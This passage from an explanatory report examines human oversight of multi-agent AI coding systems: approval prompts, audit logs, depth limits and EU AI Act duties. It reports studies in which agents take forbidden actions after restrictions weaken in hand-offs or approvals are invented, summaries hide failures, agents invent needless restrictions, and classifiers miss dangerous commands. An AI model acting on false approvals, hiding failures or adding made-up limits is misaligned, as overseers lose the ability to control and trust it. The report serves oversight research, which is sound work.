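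A background subagent's request appears in the main session, where the person can deny it without stopping the subagent. They can also give a lasting answer, such as permission for the rest of the session. Anthropic warns that this applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. Suppose the overseer lets the leaf agent use the restore tool for the rest of the session to load backups onto a test machine. If the permission covers the tool in general, another subagent could later use it to overwrite a live database without a prompt.

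A subagent that wants to delete a file can get the overseer's attention, but most subagents can't ask the user questions, so one that doubts whether three restores are enough has to put that doubt in its report.

Claude Code guards against false claims of user approval. A subagent's result reaches the orchestrator under a header that marks it as subagent output and includes a warning that any approval claimed in it carries no authority from the user. A message from one agent also doesn't count as the person's answer to another agent's pending request. If a subagent writes "the user has approved the migration", the software still treats the migration as unapproved. But the header does not test factual claims such as "Backups are verified".

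In auto mode, the classifier also reviews a subagent's work and final report before the orchestrator gets the report. This adds a second check based on more than the summary. However, Anthropic describes the classifier as a way to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, which is different from checking whether three restores justify the word "verified".

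OpenAI's Codex labels each approval request with the thread (one agent's conversation) it came from. The person can press a key to open that thread before deciding. If nobody is there to answer, the action fails and the error goes back to the agent above. Subagents inherit the permission choices the person has made during the session, even when their own settings differ. Codex also has an automatic reviewer called Auto-review.

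Opening the thread is useful when the evidence is in it. An overseer who wonders why a subagent wants to delete a folder can read what the subagent found there. For the migration, the overseer would open the thread of the agent that moves databases and find an instruction to move them. The restores are in another agent's thread, on another branch of the hierarchy, and the request doesn't link to that thread.

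### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a rate of 97 percent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too.

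Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

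That decline matters for a task like the migration because the irreversible step comes last, after the agents have finished their checks and the overseer has clicked through any requests those checks produced.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. On this evidence, having a tired person review the commands the classifier lets through adds very little.

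The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database to lose. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. But the reviewers' task was easier in one way, because the danger was visible in the command. Reviewers have much less to notice when an ordinary command is based on a wrong conclusion.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had already flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those where people approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode and may choose it according to the task, so the difference may not be due to the mode itself.

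Many users have removed the approval gate themselves. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. Some of those rejected plans must have been matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, it suggests that people will engage with a prompt that comes up rarely and asks for their judgment. This fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from developers, who put their effort into planning and rarely watched the agent work. A request to accept a conclusion is more like a plan than a command, and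 designers could present it in the same way as a plan.

### Stops that weaken into caveats

Even an attentive overseer can act only on the restrictions that reach the approval gate. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a restriction when one agent passes it to another. In one example, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent points out that sharing it requires a security review, which hasn't happened. The hand-off still mentions the review but describes it as a formality that shouldn't delay the summary. The next agent acknowledges that the review hasn't happened but still asks to send the summary.

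The researchers divide a restriction into four parts: the stop itself, the prerequisite for lifting it, the authority who can grant that prerequisite, and a fallback the agent may use in the meantime. They ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewing agent had correctly identified the restriction, and the real permissions never changed. The researchers varied only the hand-off to a separate agent, which then chose an action without access to the full policy.

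| What the hand-off did | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the restriction on directly | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7 percent | 60.8 percent |
| Summarized through several steps | 97.2 percent | 31.9 percent |
| Fitted the restriction into an existing plan | 65.3 percent | 29.2 percent |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4 percent | 33.3 percent |
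| Summarized in a format that preserved its structure | 27.8 percent | 0 percent |

The study is better evidence of how a restriction can fail than of how often it does. All the tasks were synthetic, and the researchers designed the hand-offs to put pressure on the restriction. They also told the final agent to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to treat caveats as a bar to acting, so once a stop had become a caveat, an agent that took the forbidden action was partly following instructions. The rates also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 58.3 percent of the time.

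In its most useful result, agents chose the forbidden action 81.2 percent of the time with no repair, 73.4 percent when the researchers added only the missing prerequisite, and zero percent when they added only an explicit stop.

A person needs a plain count, such as "3 of 40 backups tested", to see the problem, but the count alone may not stop the migration. An agent could pass it along accurately and start the migration anyway. If the checks have to be complete before the migration, the report should include that rule as well as the count.

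Sun and colleagues also tried leaving the damaged hand-offs unchanged and changing the final agent's instructions. Telling it to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and telling it to request human approval cut them to zero. But the hand-off still described the missing review as a formality, and a person who received the request might get the same description. The experiment measured whether the agent asked for approval, and it included no people to respond.

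### Approvals that nobody gave

Summaries can also add permissions and restrictions that weren't in the original. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for these additions in the summaries that agents write of their own history during compaction. Each task had a ledger of which actions the agent could take, which it couldn't, and which needed a named person's approval, so Chu could check every claim about permission against it.

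A program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers then judged them. On new tasks, the readers confirmed an invented or overextended restriction in 1.2 percent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 percent by gpt-oss-20b. False claims of approval were rarer, at 0.1 and 1.3 percent. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag.

False approvals often began as real ones. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. When Chu ran the next stage four times from that summary, the agent renamed the folder twice. When the sentence about the approval was replaced with neutral filler, the agent never renamed the folder. In other cases, someone with no authority had made a remark, such as that a certain kind of change doesn't need approval, and the agent had treated it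 as permission.

Across two sets of these reruns, removing the false approvals reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Agents that had the full history instead of a summary took no unauthorized actions. Chu decided to pool these two sets only after seeing the results. A later set had a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Both models are small, so the rates may not apply to models people use for serious work.

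Chu also cites two figures from OpenAI, but they measure something different. During reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, OpenAI flagged 2.15 percent of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27 percent of another's for containing instructions to hide failures or to make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI reported that better grading lowered the rate in later training runs. A separate OpenAI report is closer to Chu's subject because it describes an agent that obeyed restrictions its predecessor had invented.

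Such additions don't always matter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes another of OpenAI's cases, in which a model working on a web service added to its summary a paragraph freeing itself from the usual role of a chatbot. It then continued the task as before, and a later summary dropped the paragraph.

Invented restrictions are safer than invented approvals, but they lead to needless requests, which add to the fatigue. On the tasks used for development, Chu traced most of these restrictions to the agent's own earlier reasoning, often a guess that an ordinary action might need approval. The agents' only instruction on the subject was "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a line stating that an action needs approval only where the rules or the user's request require it. On those tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent. Episodes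 with an unnecessary request for approval fell from 278 to 112 out of 1,920, while necessary requests hardly changed. The change is easy to make and helps where the rules are written down, but elsewhere it could discourage an agent from asking when it should.

### Limits in code

If people approve almost everything and restrictions weaken as agents pass them on, it makes sense to enforce the important limits in software, where they don't depend on a reviewer staying alert or on agents summarizing them accurately. Instructions are less dependable even without a hand-off. OpenAI found that its models retained them less reliably on long runs.

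Claude Code has several limits of this kind. A "deny" rule blocks a tool or command in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Because the classifier is a model, this limit is less certain than a deny rule. For finer control, a developer can attach a script that inspects each command before it runs. In Anthropic's example, a subagent answers questions about a database. Its instructions are to refuse requests to change data, and the script blocks any change it attempts anyway.

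Willison accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test still got through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. His main worry is attackers who plant instructions for the agent to find, though the same limits would also reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes. The drawback is that someone has to reconfigure the restricted environment whenever the agent needs a new capability.

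This approach works best when an action is dangerous whatever the reason for it. Hardly any agent should publish a company's passwords, so a rule can forbid it without anyone having to understand the agent's reasoning. But the overseer wants the database migration to go ahead if the backups work. Whether a rule allows or denies the command, it can't distinguish a well-tested migration from the untested one.

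Software can help if someone turns the conclusion into a condition that a script can check. Before each database moves, the script could check the restore tool's log to confirm that a restore of that database's backup was completed without warnings. In the example, it would let 2 of the 40 databases through. The script would read the log directly, so its result wouldn't depend on what the layers in between had written. But someone has to think of the condition beforehand, and problems often come from conditions nobody thought of. A developer might require a completed restore but forget that the two machines sort text differently.

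Limits can also reduce the harm from a wrong conclusion. The company could move one database first, or keep the old servers running for a month. As in the earlier cost example, checks stop being worthwhile once a wrong approval would do little enough harm. The overseer's understanding matters most for steps that nobody can undo.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Under European law, the person has to understand the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to carry out.

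The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that something is wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it. Under the article, the system should also help people stay aware of automation bias. How much of this a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

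Deployers have a related duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

"High-risk" is a legal category that includes many systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general coding agent isn't high-risk merely because its mistakes could be expensive, so a company using agents to move its own databases would probably have no duty under Article 14. An agent hierarchy that screened job applicants would probably be covered.

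These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An approval prompt that shows only a command and two buttons would be a poor way to meet Article 14, although the article doesn't require a person to approve every action and doesn't mention hierarchies of agents. Such a prompt lets a person stop the system but gives them little help in interpreting the output they are supposed to judge. If the orchestrator in the hiring example reported "This applicant doesn't meet the requirements", the reviewer would need to know whether a subagent had read the whole application or only its first page.

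### A prompt for the migration

Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, such as the migration. A good approval prompt for the migration would show the action and the conclusion together and include the four parts that Sun and colleagues identified in a restriction.

| Part of the prompt | What it would show for the migration |
|---|---|
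| Action | Move 40 databases to the new servers, then switch off the old ones; the exact command and the name of the subagent asking |
| What nobody can undo | Once the old servers are erased, the backups are the only other copy |
| Conclusion and evidence | 3 of 40 backups restored, the first three in alphabetical order; one warning about text sorting, with a link to line 212 of the restore log |
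| Stop | Don't start while any backup is untested or has an unexplained warning |
| What would lift it | 37 more restores, which take about five hours, and an explanation of the warning |
| Who can lift it | A database engineer for the warning; the overseer for any risk that remains |
| Fallback | Test the other 37 backups now and ask again |

Software should fill in the command, the counts and the link. The overseer or an engineer would set the stop before the work begins, since an agent that writes its own stop can weaken it.

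Buttons labelled "Approve" and "Deny" also limit the overseer to choosing between the whole migration and nothing. The prompt could instead offer "Test the remaining 37 backups" and "Migrate with 37 backups untested". An overseer might still pick the second, perhaps for a good reason, such as a lease on the old servers that ends tonight, but they would have to read what they were accepting.

If a prompt this long appeared 50 times a day, the overseer would soon start approving it without reading it. The classifier and the deny rules can handle routine commands, which leaves the overseer with the few decisions that depend on how much risk the company wants to take.

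The approval should cover only this migration, and the software should store the approval and its conditions outside any agent's summary. If the overseer withdraws the approval, or a new warning appears before the migration begins, the software should cancel the approval and ask again.

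## Audit trails and recovering the evidence afterwards

An audit trail can prevent a mistake only if the overseer uses it before approving. Defenders of deep hierarchies can reply that no evidence is lost, because the software records what every agent read, did and reported. This is nearly true in the backup example, where the leaf agent's count and its warning are both on disk while the overseer reads "The migration is ready". But to use them in time, the overseer has to suspect that they matter, find the right transcript among 84 and understand it. Someone who opens that transcript after the company has erased the old servers may learn how the data was lost, but it will be too late to recover it.

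### What Claude Code keeps

According to Anthropic, compacting the main conversation does not change the subagents' separate transcripts, so a person can still read details that are no longer in the orchestrator's context. The default retention limit of 30 days is long enough to investigate a migration that fails overnight, but not one whose damage first appears in a quarterly report.

The panel of running agents is less useful afterwards, because a subagent's row disappears as soon as the subagent succeeds, or 30 seconds after it fails. The backup check ended normally, so its row would disappear immediately. Recent versions let the user reopen some earlier transcripts from a menu, but an overseer who arrives at the approval gate an hour later has to know to look there.

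The overseer can also ask Claude to resume a finished subagent, which still has its history of commands, results and reasoning. For example, the overseer can ask the leaf agent how many backups it restored, because its history includes the restores, whereas the orchestrator has only the word "verified".

A company that wants a central record can export Claude Code's activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry records each operation, such as a command, as a span. Spans are nested to show which operation started which, and Claude Code nests a subagent's spans under the call that started it. This tracing is a beta feature and is off by default. Even when it is on, it omits prompt text and tool inputs and outputs unless someone enables those too.

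With tool outputs turned on, the trace includes what commands and file reads returned, normally up to 60 KB each. It doesn't include what a subagent reported to the agent above it, because Claude Code doesn't export the output of the tool that starts subagents to the trace. A separate setting logs the text of the models' responses, which should capture those reports. A company that turned on only tracing and tool outputs could therefore believe it had a complete record while missing the reports in which the doubt was dropped.

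The exported events also record each permission decision and its source. The label "config" covers permission rules, the current mode and any permission the user granted earlier in the session. If the migration command ran under that label, the event wouldn't show whether a person had agreed to it.

### Codex and the shared standard

Codex can export events too, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes similar defaults. The export is off until someone enables it, and by default it omits the user's prompts. For each tool result, it includes the duration, whether the call succeeded and a snippet of the output. A snippet of the restore log might well stop before the warning on line 212.

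In OpenAI's service for developers building their own agents, the live event stream can omit messages between agents. OpenAI tells developers to use the saved record to inspect each subagent's history. That record also identifies which agent ran a given command.

In June 2026 Codex began encrypting the instructions that an agent sends to its subagents, so the local history now contains an unreadable string in place of the task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported in July that this applied to the two larger GPT-5.6 models but not the smallest. OpenAI hadn't explained the change. Users suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors from training on the instructions, and The Decoder thought data privacy was just as plausible a reason. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) points out that the subagent's output remains readable.

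Without the instructions, an investigator could read that the leaf agent had restored three of 40 backups, but not whether it had been told to test all of them and stopped early or had been told to try only a few. Users have proposed that Codex keep the encrypted message for delivery and store a readable copy for audits, and a modified version of Codex already does this.

A common format would make it easier to combine records from different products. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes one, with standard names for an agent's run, its identifier and the conversation it belongs to. The format is still in development and may change, so TrueFoundry, a software vendor, advises companies to adopt it but keep track of versions. The format also makes message content optional, which is sensible because messages can contain passwords or personal data.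 But a trace without content can show which agent called which, how long each took and how many tokens it used, and still contain nothing about the backups.

### Following a claim back to its source

To trace a claim, an investigator needs a record of which agent reported to which, what each one wrote, and what it had seen when it wrote it. The table lists the parts of that record and what Claude Code's local files contain for each.

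| What the record needs | Its use in the migration | In Claude Code's files |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child identifiers | Lead from the orchestrator down to the leaf agent | A small file names the exact call that started each subagent |
| The exact report at each hand-off | Shows where "3 of 40" and "sampled" disappeared | In the transcripts |
| Tool results | Contain the restore output and the text of the warning | In the transcripts, or in a separate folder if they are large |
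| A link from each claim to its evidence | Leads from "Backups are verified" to three restores | Only if an agent writes one |

The first and third entries in the last column draw on *Inside the subagent trace file*, a programmer's description of the files on disk. The identifier matters because a transcript's location doesn't show which call it answers. Without the identifier, the investigator could match a report to the wrong subagent if an agent had started two with similar tasks.

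The record should also include the report as the recipient got it, which can differ from what the subagent wrote because Claude Code sometimes adds a warning line or a note that the subagent didn't finish. An agent may also have read "3 of 40", had its history replaced by a summary (compaction), and written its own report from that summary. Claude Code logs compaction in a subagent's transcript, so an investigator can check whether it happened between the reading and the writing.

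With these records, an investigator can trace the migration claim quickly, reading only four short messages and part of one log. The investigator starts with the orchestrator's reply and finds the report about backups among those it received, which reads "Backups are verified". The report's identifier leads to the agent that wrote it, whose transcript contains the message it had received, "Sampled backups restore". The leaf agent's report of three restores and a warning is one layer further down, and the commands and the log are below that.

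The search was easy because the investigator knew which claim to follow, but an overseer at the approval gate would not know that. To notice the 37 missing restores, either of them would have to check the log against a list of all 40 databases.

A record with one entry per item makes such gaps visible. An experimental feature in Codex comes close to this. It reads a spreadsheet, starts one subagent for each row, and requires each to report exactly once in a fixed format. If a subagent ends without reporting, Codex marks an error on its row in the results. With one row for each database, an untested backup would appear as an error or a blank instead of being hidden by a sentence about the others. An agent could still fill in its row without running the restore, so the evidence still needs to be checked.

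### How long the record takes to read

An overseer who doesn't know which claim is weak might try to read everything. As an illustration, suppose each of the 64 subagents in the lowest layer leaves a transcript of 50,000 tokens. At about 0.75 words per token, that makes

64 × 50,000 × 0.75 = 2.4 million words.

Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 160 hours, or four working weeks. The reader would also have to stay alert throughout, because the line that matters may look like thousands of others.

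Reading a sample is cheaper but finds little. If k of N transcripts contain a fault and the overseer reads n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a single faulty transcript this comes to n/N, so 5 of the 64 give the same chance of about 8 percent as a sample of five final reports. But five full transcripts would take twelve and a half hours to read. For an even chance, the overseer would have to read 32 of them, which would take 80 hours. If four transcripts had the fault, a sample of five would still find one only 28 percent of the time. All these figures assume that the reader recognizes the fault on seeing it.

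The final reports are much shorter than the transcripts. If each of the 64 agents ended with a 50-word report, a person could read them all in about 13 minutes. This would be enough in the backup example, because the leaf agent put both the count and the warning in its report. Software could gather the lowest-layer reports on one page and show it at the approval gate. Any doubt that a leaf agent left out of its report would be missing from the page, and someone would have to look for it in the transcript.

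### Summarizing the logs and searching them

Another model could summarize the logs to save the overseer 160 hours of reading, but it would have to select what matters, as the agents did. Given three successful restores and one warning about text sorting, it may write "Backup restores completed successfully", and the overseer still wouldn't learn about the warning. The new summary might even be more persuasive than the old one, because it is based on a review of the complete record.

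Long transcripts make this worse. If 3.2 million tokens don't fit in one model's context, the reviewing system has to divide them among several agents and merge their reports, so it has its own layers and hand-offs. Liu's experiments showed that a model that reads the full record can write a better summary than one that reads only earlier summaries. That benefit shrinks if no single agent sees the whole record.

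A targeted search avoids the problem when it returns the original text instead of a new account. A script could search the logs for a completed restore of each of the 40 databases and print the 37 names without a match. No model would have to judge whether the gap was worth mentioning, and the overseer could check any name by opening the log.

A model can also run the search if it has to return exact passages with their locations. Software can then confirm that each passage appears there in the log. This catches invented quotations but not selective ones, since a model could return three lines that record success and omit the warning. Asking for every line that contains "warning" is safer, because an ordinary text search can find them all.

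A search of the logs helps only if somebody has thought of what to look for. If the restore tool had printed "notice: sort order differs", a search for "warning" would have missed it. A summary of the logs can give the overseer more to search for, such as a difference in how the two machines sort text. But a summary that mentions no problems isn't a reason to approve.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

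After a migration has failed, an investigator wants to know which agent went wrong and when. Researchers who try to automate this call it failure attribution. In the version that *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines, a failed run leaves a transcript

H = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ),

where each hᵢ is one agent's output at step i. A label e marks the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure, and a program has to predict it from the transcript. If its prediction is ê, then step accuracy is P(ê = e). Agent accuracy requires only that the predicted step belongs to the right agent. It is easier to achieve, since one agent may act many times.

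Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, compared three ways of using a language model to find the step in a log that contains the error. The model could look at the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve it and choose the half with the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which reviews this research, calls the resulting accuracy "miserable", even for the leading models of the time.

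Newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests one that models how an error spreads from one step to later ones. That method had the best step accuracy of those compared on both parts of Who&When, but every method was still markedly less accurate at identifying steps than agents.

| Part of the benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
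|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted systems | 53.45 percent | 18.97 percent |
| Automatically generated systems | 42.06 percent | 29.35 percent |

An investigator who relied on direct screening for a hand-crafted system would go to the wrong step about four times in five. The method might still save time if the investigator used its answer as a place to start reading. *DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods often give shallow answers and get worse on long traces, which suggests they would struggle with a hierarchy of 84 subagents. Research is moving quickly, and *RecordRoute* (2026) cites more than a dozen methods and benchmarks.

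Definitions of the mistake the program should find also differ. *DCFA* looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. In the backup example, if the leaf agent was told to test all 40, that mistake was its decision to stop at three. If it was told to test a few, the mistake came later, perhaps when the second-layer agent dropped the numbers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Here that step was erasing the old servers, because until then someone could still have ordered the other restores. The investigator would therefore identify the agent that ran the final command, even though it had good reason to think the command was safe.

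Either definition identifies a single step, but the doubt in the example was lost over several. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes an analysis of more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems, which found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. If a system's reports have no field for the number of items tested, correcting the agent that dropped the count won't keep the count from being lost again.

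Most of this research also starts from a run that someone already knows has failed, but the overseer at the approval gate doesn't know whether the run has failed. A method called AgentRx may be easier to adapt, because it has a model write conditions that a correct run should satisfy and then checks each step against them. A designer could run these checks before approval, so that a person wouldn't have to think of every condition.

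### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU AI Act's logging duties, like its oversight duties in Article 14, cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and won't apply before December 2027.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

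If Claude Code's transcripts were the logs in question, their default retention period of 30 days would be too short for a hiring system. The company would have to extend the period or export the records. It would also have to check what the export contains, since six months of traces without message text would do little to explain why the system had rejected an applicant.

The Act's logging rules are most specific for systems that identify people from a distance. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This comes close to linking a conclusion to its evidence. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose but doesn't list what each entry must contain, so the provider of a hiring system would have to decide whether to record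 how many pages of an application a subagent had read.

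## Limits on how many layers agents may form

An overseer who can't read 84 transcripts might prefer a hierarchy with fewer layers. If the leaf agent in the backup example had reported directly to the orchestrator, its report would not have passed through the two agents that turned "3 of 40" into "verified". The orchestrator would have read the count and the warning, and only its own reply could have left them out. Makers of agent software already limit depth, though mostly for other reasons.

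### Current limits and their history

Claude Code's default limit on layers of subagents changed three times in just over six weeks, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). Until June 2026, its subagents couldn't start subagents of their own.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Subagent layers allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 June | Claude Code | 1 |
| 10 June | Claude Code | 5 |
| 21 July | Claude Code | 1 |
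| 24 July | Claude Code | 3 |
| November | Claude Code | 3 |
| Spring | Codex | 1 |
| September | OpenClaw | 5 |

Anthropic doesn't explain in the notes why it turned nesting off on 21 July or why it restored three layers three days later. Users can choose a different number of layers and can stop a particular subagent from delegating.

In the spring, OpenAI advised Codex users to keep the default depth of one unless they specifically needed agents to delegate further. By September, the Chinese edition of the Codex documentation listed a cap on how many agent threads could be open at once, but no depth setting. OpenAI's service for developers who build their own agents has no fixed depth limit, but it limits how many subagents can work at the same time across the whole hierarchy, with a default of three.

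OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives five layers of sub-agents as both the default limit and the maximum. Each agent receives results only from the agents directly below it and combines them before reporting to the level above. At the default limit, a finding from the lowest layer goes through six hand-offs to reach the person.

### Why the makers limit depth

The makers' stated reasons are mostly about cost and runaway delegation. When nesting arrived in June, Anthropic (2026) said the depth cap of five was "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". In July it added a cap of 200 subagents per session to stop "runaway delegation loops", and a limit of 20 running at once so that a single message couldn't start an unlimited number. Anthropic (2026) removed the cap of 200 in August because it blocked new subagents in long sessions, but kept the other two limits.

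OpenAI gave similar reasons for the Codex limit. A broad instruction to delegate can lead each new agent to delegate again, which uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer. OpenAI also mentioned predictability, which is closer to an overseer's concerns than any other reason these makers gave.

The arithmetic explains the concern about cost. OpenClaw lets each agent have five active subagents by default, and every agent that delegates gets its own allowance. With five layers, these limits would permit

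5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

subagents at once. With three layers the total would be 155.

Anthropic used the interface to address what the person could see. The June release included the panel that shows the whole hierarchy and counts the agents below each row. In July, Anthropic also made agents less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent. This should help the overseer as well as the budget, because handing over a whole task adds another summary without dividing the work.

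Still, a limit chosen to control cost may not suit the overseer. If models become cheaper, a maker could reasonably allow more layers, even if each layer filters out as much doubt as before.

### Williamson's model of control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the case against tall hierarchies a mathematical form in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He argued that firms don't keep growing partly because instructions and information change as they pass through successive levels. To illustrate this, he cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which each person redrew the previous person's sketch and an owl became a cat.

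In the model, every manager supervises s people, and only those at the lowest level produce anything. A fraction α of what a superior intends survives each level. A firm with n levels, counting the top, has sⁿ⁻¹ people at the bottom, and its output is

Q = θ(αs)ⁿ⁻¹,

where θ is what each of them would produce under perfect control. If s is 4 and α is 0.8, another level multiplies the number of workers by 4 but output by only 3.2. The firm pays all of them, as well as the managers in between, so at some point another level isn't worth adding.

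The same form can describe the share of hedges that reach the person at the top. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of hedges survive each hand-off, including the last one to that person. A hedge from depth d goes through d + 1 hand-offs, so the share that arrives is 0.8ᵈ⁺¹.

| Depth | Leaf agents at a fan-out of 4 | Share of hedges that reach the overseer | Hedges lost if each leaf agent has one |
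|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 percent | About 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 41 percent | About 38 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 26 percent | About 756 |

The last column shows how much a person could be missing in a large hierarchy. It isn't a reason to prefer four agents to 64, because the larger hierarchies also do far more work.

Williamson was mainly concerned with control from above, and agents lose information in that direction too. A leaf agent may not mention a warning unless it knows that a person will switch off the old servers based on its report. Suppose that each delegation has an 80 percent chance of passing this purpose on. The chance that the purpose reaches the leaf agent and the warning then gets back up is 0.8²ᵈ⁺¹ at depth d, which is 51 percent at a depth of one, 21 percent at three and 9 percent at five.

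The analogy is weakest in assuming that each hand-off removes a constant fraction of hedges. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost about half of their hedges at the first hand-off and lost them more slowly after that. If half of the hedges survive the first hand-off and 95 percent survive each later one, then 48 percent arrive from a depth of one, 43 percent from three and 39 percent from five. On those figures, cutting a hierarchy from five layers to one would save only about one hedge in eleven.

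Improving each hand-off could preserve more hedges than reducing the number of hand-offs. If 95 percent of hedges survived each hand-off, 81 percent would reach the top from a depth of three, compared with 64 percent from a depth of one at the original rate. If software copies a count upward unchanged, the count reaches the top from any depth.

### Deep or wide

Cutting layers leaves the same amount of work, so each orchestrator has to read more reports. A job that needs 64 leaf agents requires three layers if each orchestrator manages 4 agents, and two layers if each manages 8. With a single layer, one orchestrator has to read all 64 reports.

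Suppose that an agent merging four reports keeps 90 percent of the hedges in them. In the three-layer design, the second-layer agents, the first-layer agents and the orchestrator each merge four, so the share that survives all three merges is

0.9³ = 0.729.

The leaf agents write the same reports in every design, so any loss at that step doesn't affect the comparison. The flat design beats the three-layer one only if the orchestrator keeps more than 72.9 percent of the hedges when it merges 64 reports at once. A two-layer design would beat the three-layer one if each merge of eight reports kept more than about 85.4 percent.

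Whether an orchestrator can handle sixty-four reports at once depends partly on their length. At 50 words each, they total 3,200 words, or roughly 4,300 tokens, which is less than half a percent of Claude Fable 5.2's million-token context. At 2,000 words each, they would take up about 17 percent, in addition to everything else the orchestrator had read. The text would still fit, but the model might overlook a hedge in the middle.

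In both designs, the orchestrator has to fit the results of 64 agents into one reply of perhaps 200 words. Another advantage of the flat design is that the orchestrator has all the original reports when it decides what to cut. It could therefore connect the text-sorting warning with the different software on the new servers, because no agent in between would have cut either fact.

But limits on fan-out can push users toward depth. By default, an OpenClaw agent can have only five active subagents, and the highest setting is 20. At the default setting, a single orchestrator would need 13 rounds to run 64 checks, which would take over two hours if each check took ten minutes. With three layers, all 64 could run at the same time, because every agent in the middle has its own subagent allowance.

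Claude Code, by contrast, applies its limit of 20 agents at a time to the whole session, so adding layers doesn't let more agents run at once. A single layer could finish the 64 checks in four rounds, or about 40 minutes. This design is a better model for limits meant to help the overseer, because it doesn't reward users for adding layers.

### Compaction adds summaries that the limit doesn't count

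A depth limit restricts layers of agents but not compactions, which also put a summary between an agent and the evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude Code compacts both the main conversation and subagents' conversations when their contexts fill up.

A lower depth limit can even lead to more compaction. A Claude Code subagent at the limit lacks the tool for starting others, so it does its whole task itself. With a limit of two in the backup example, the second-layer agent would have restored the backups and seen the count and the warning itself. That is an improvement, but the agent would also have had to fit the work of several leaf agents into one context.

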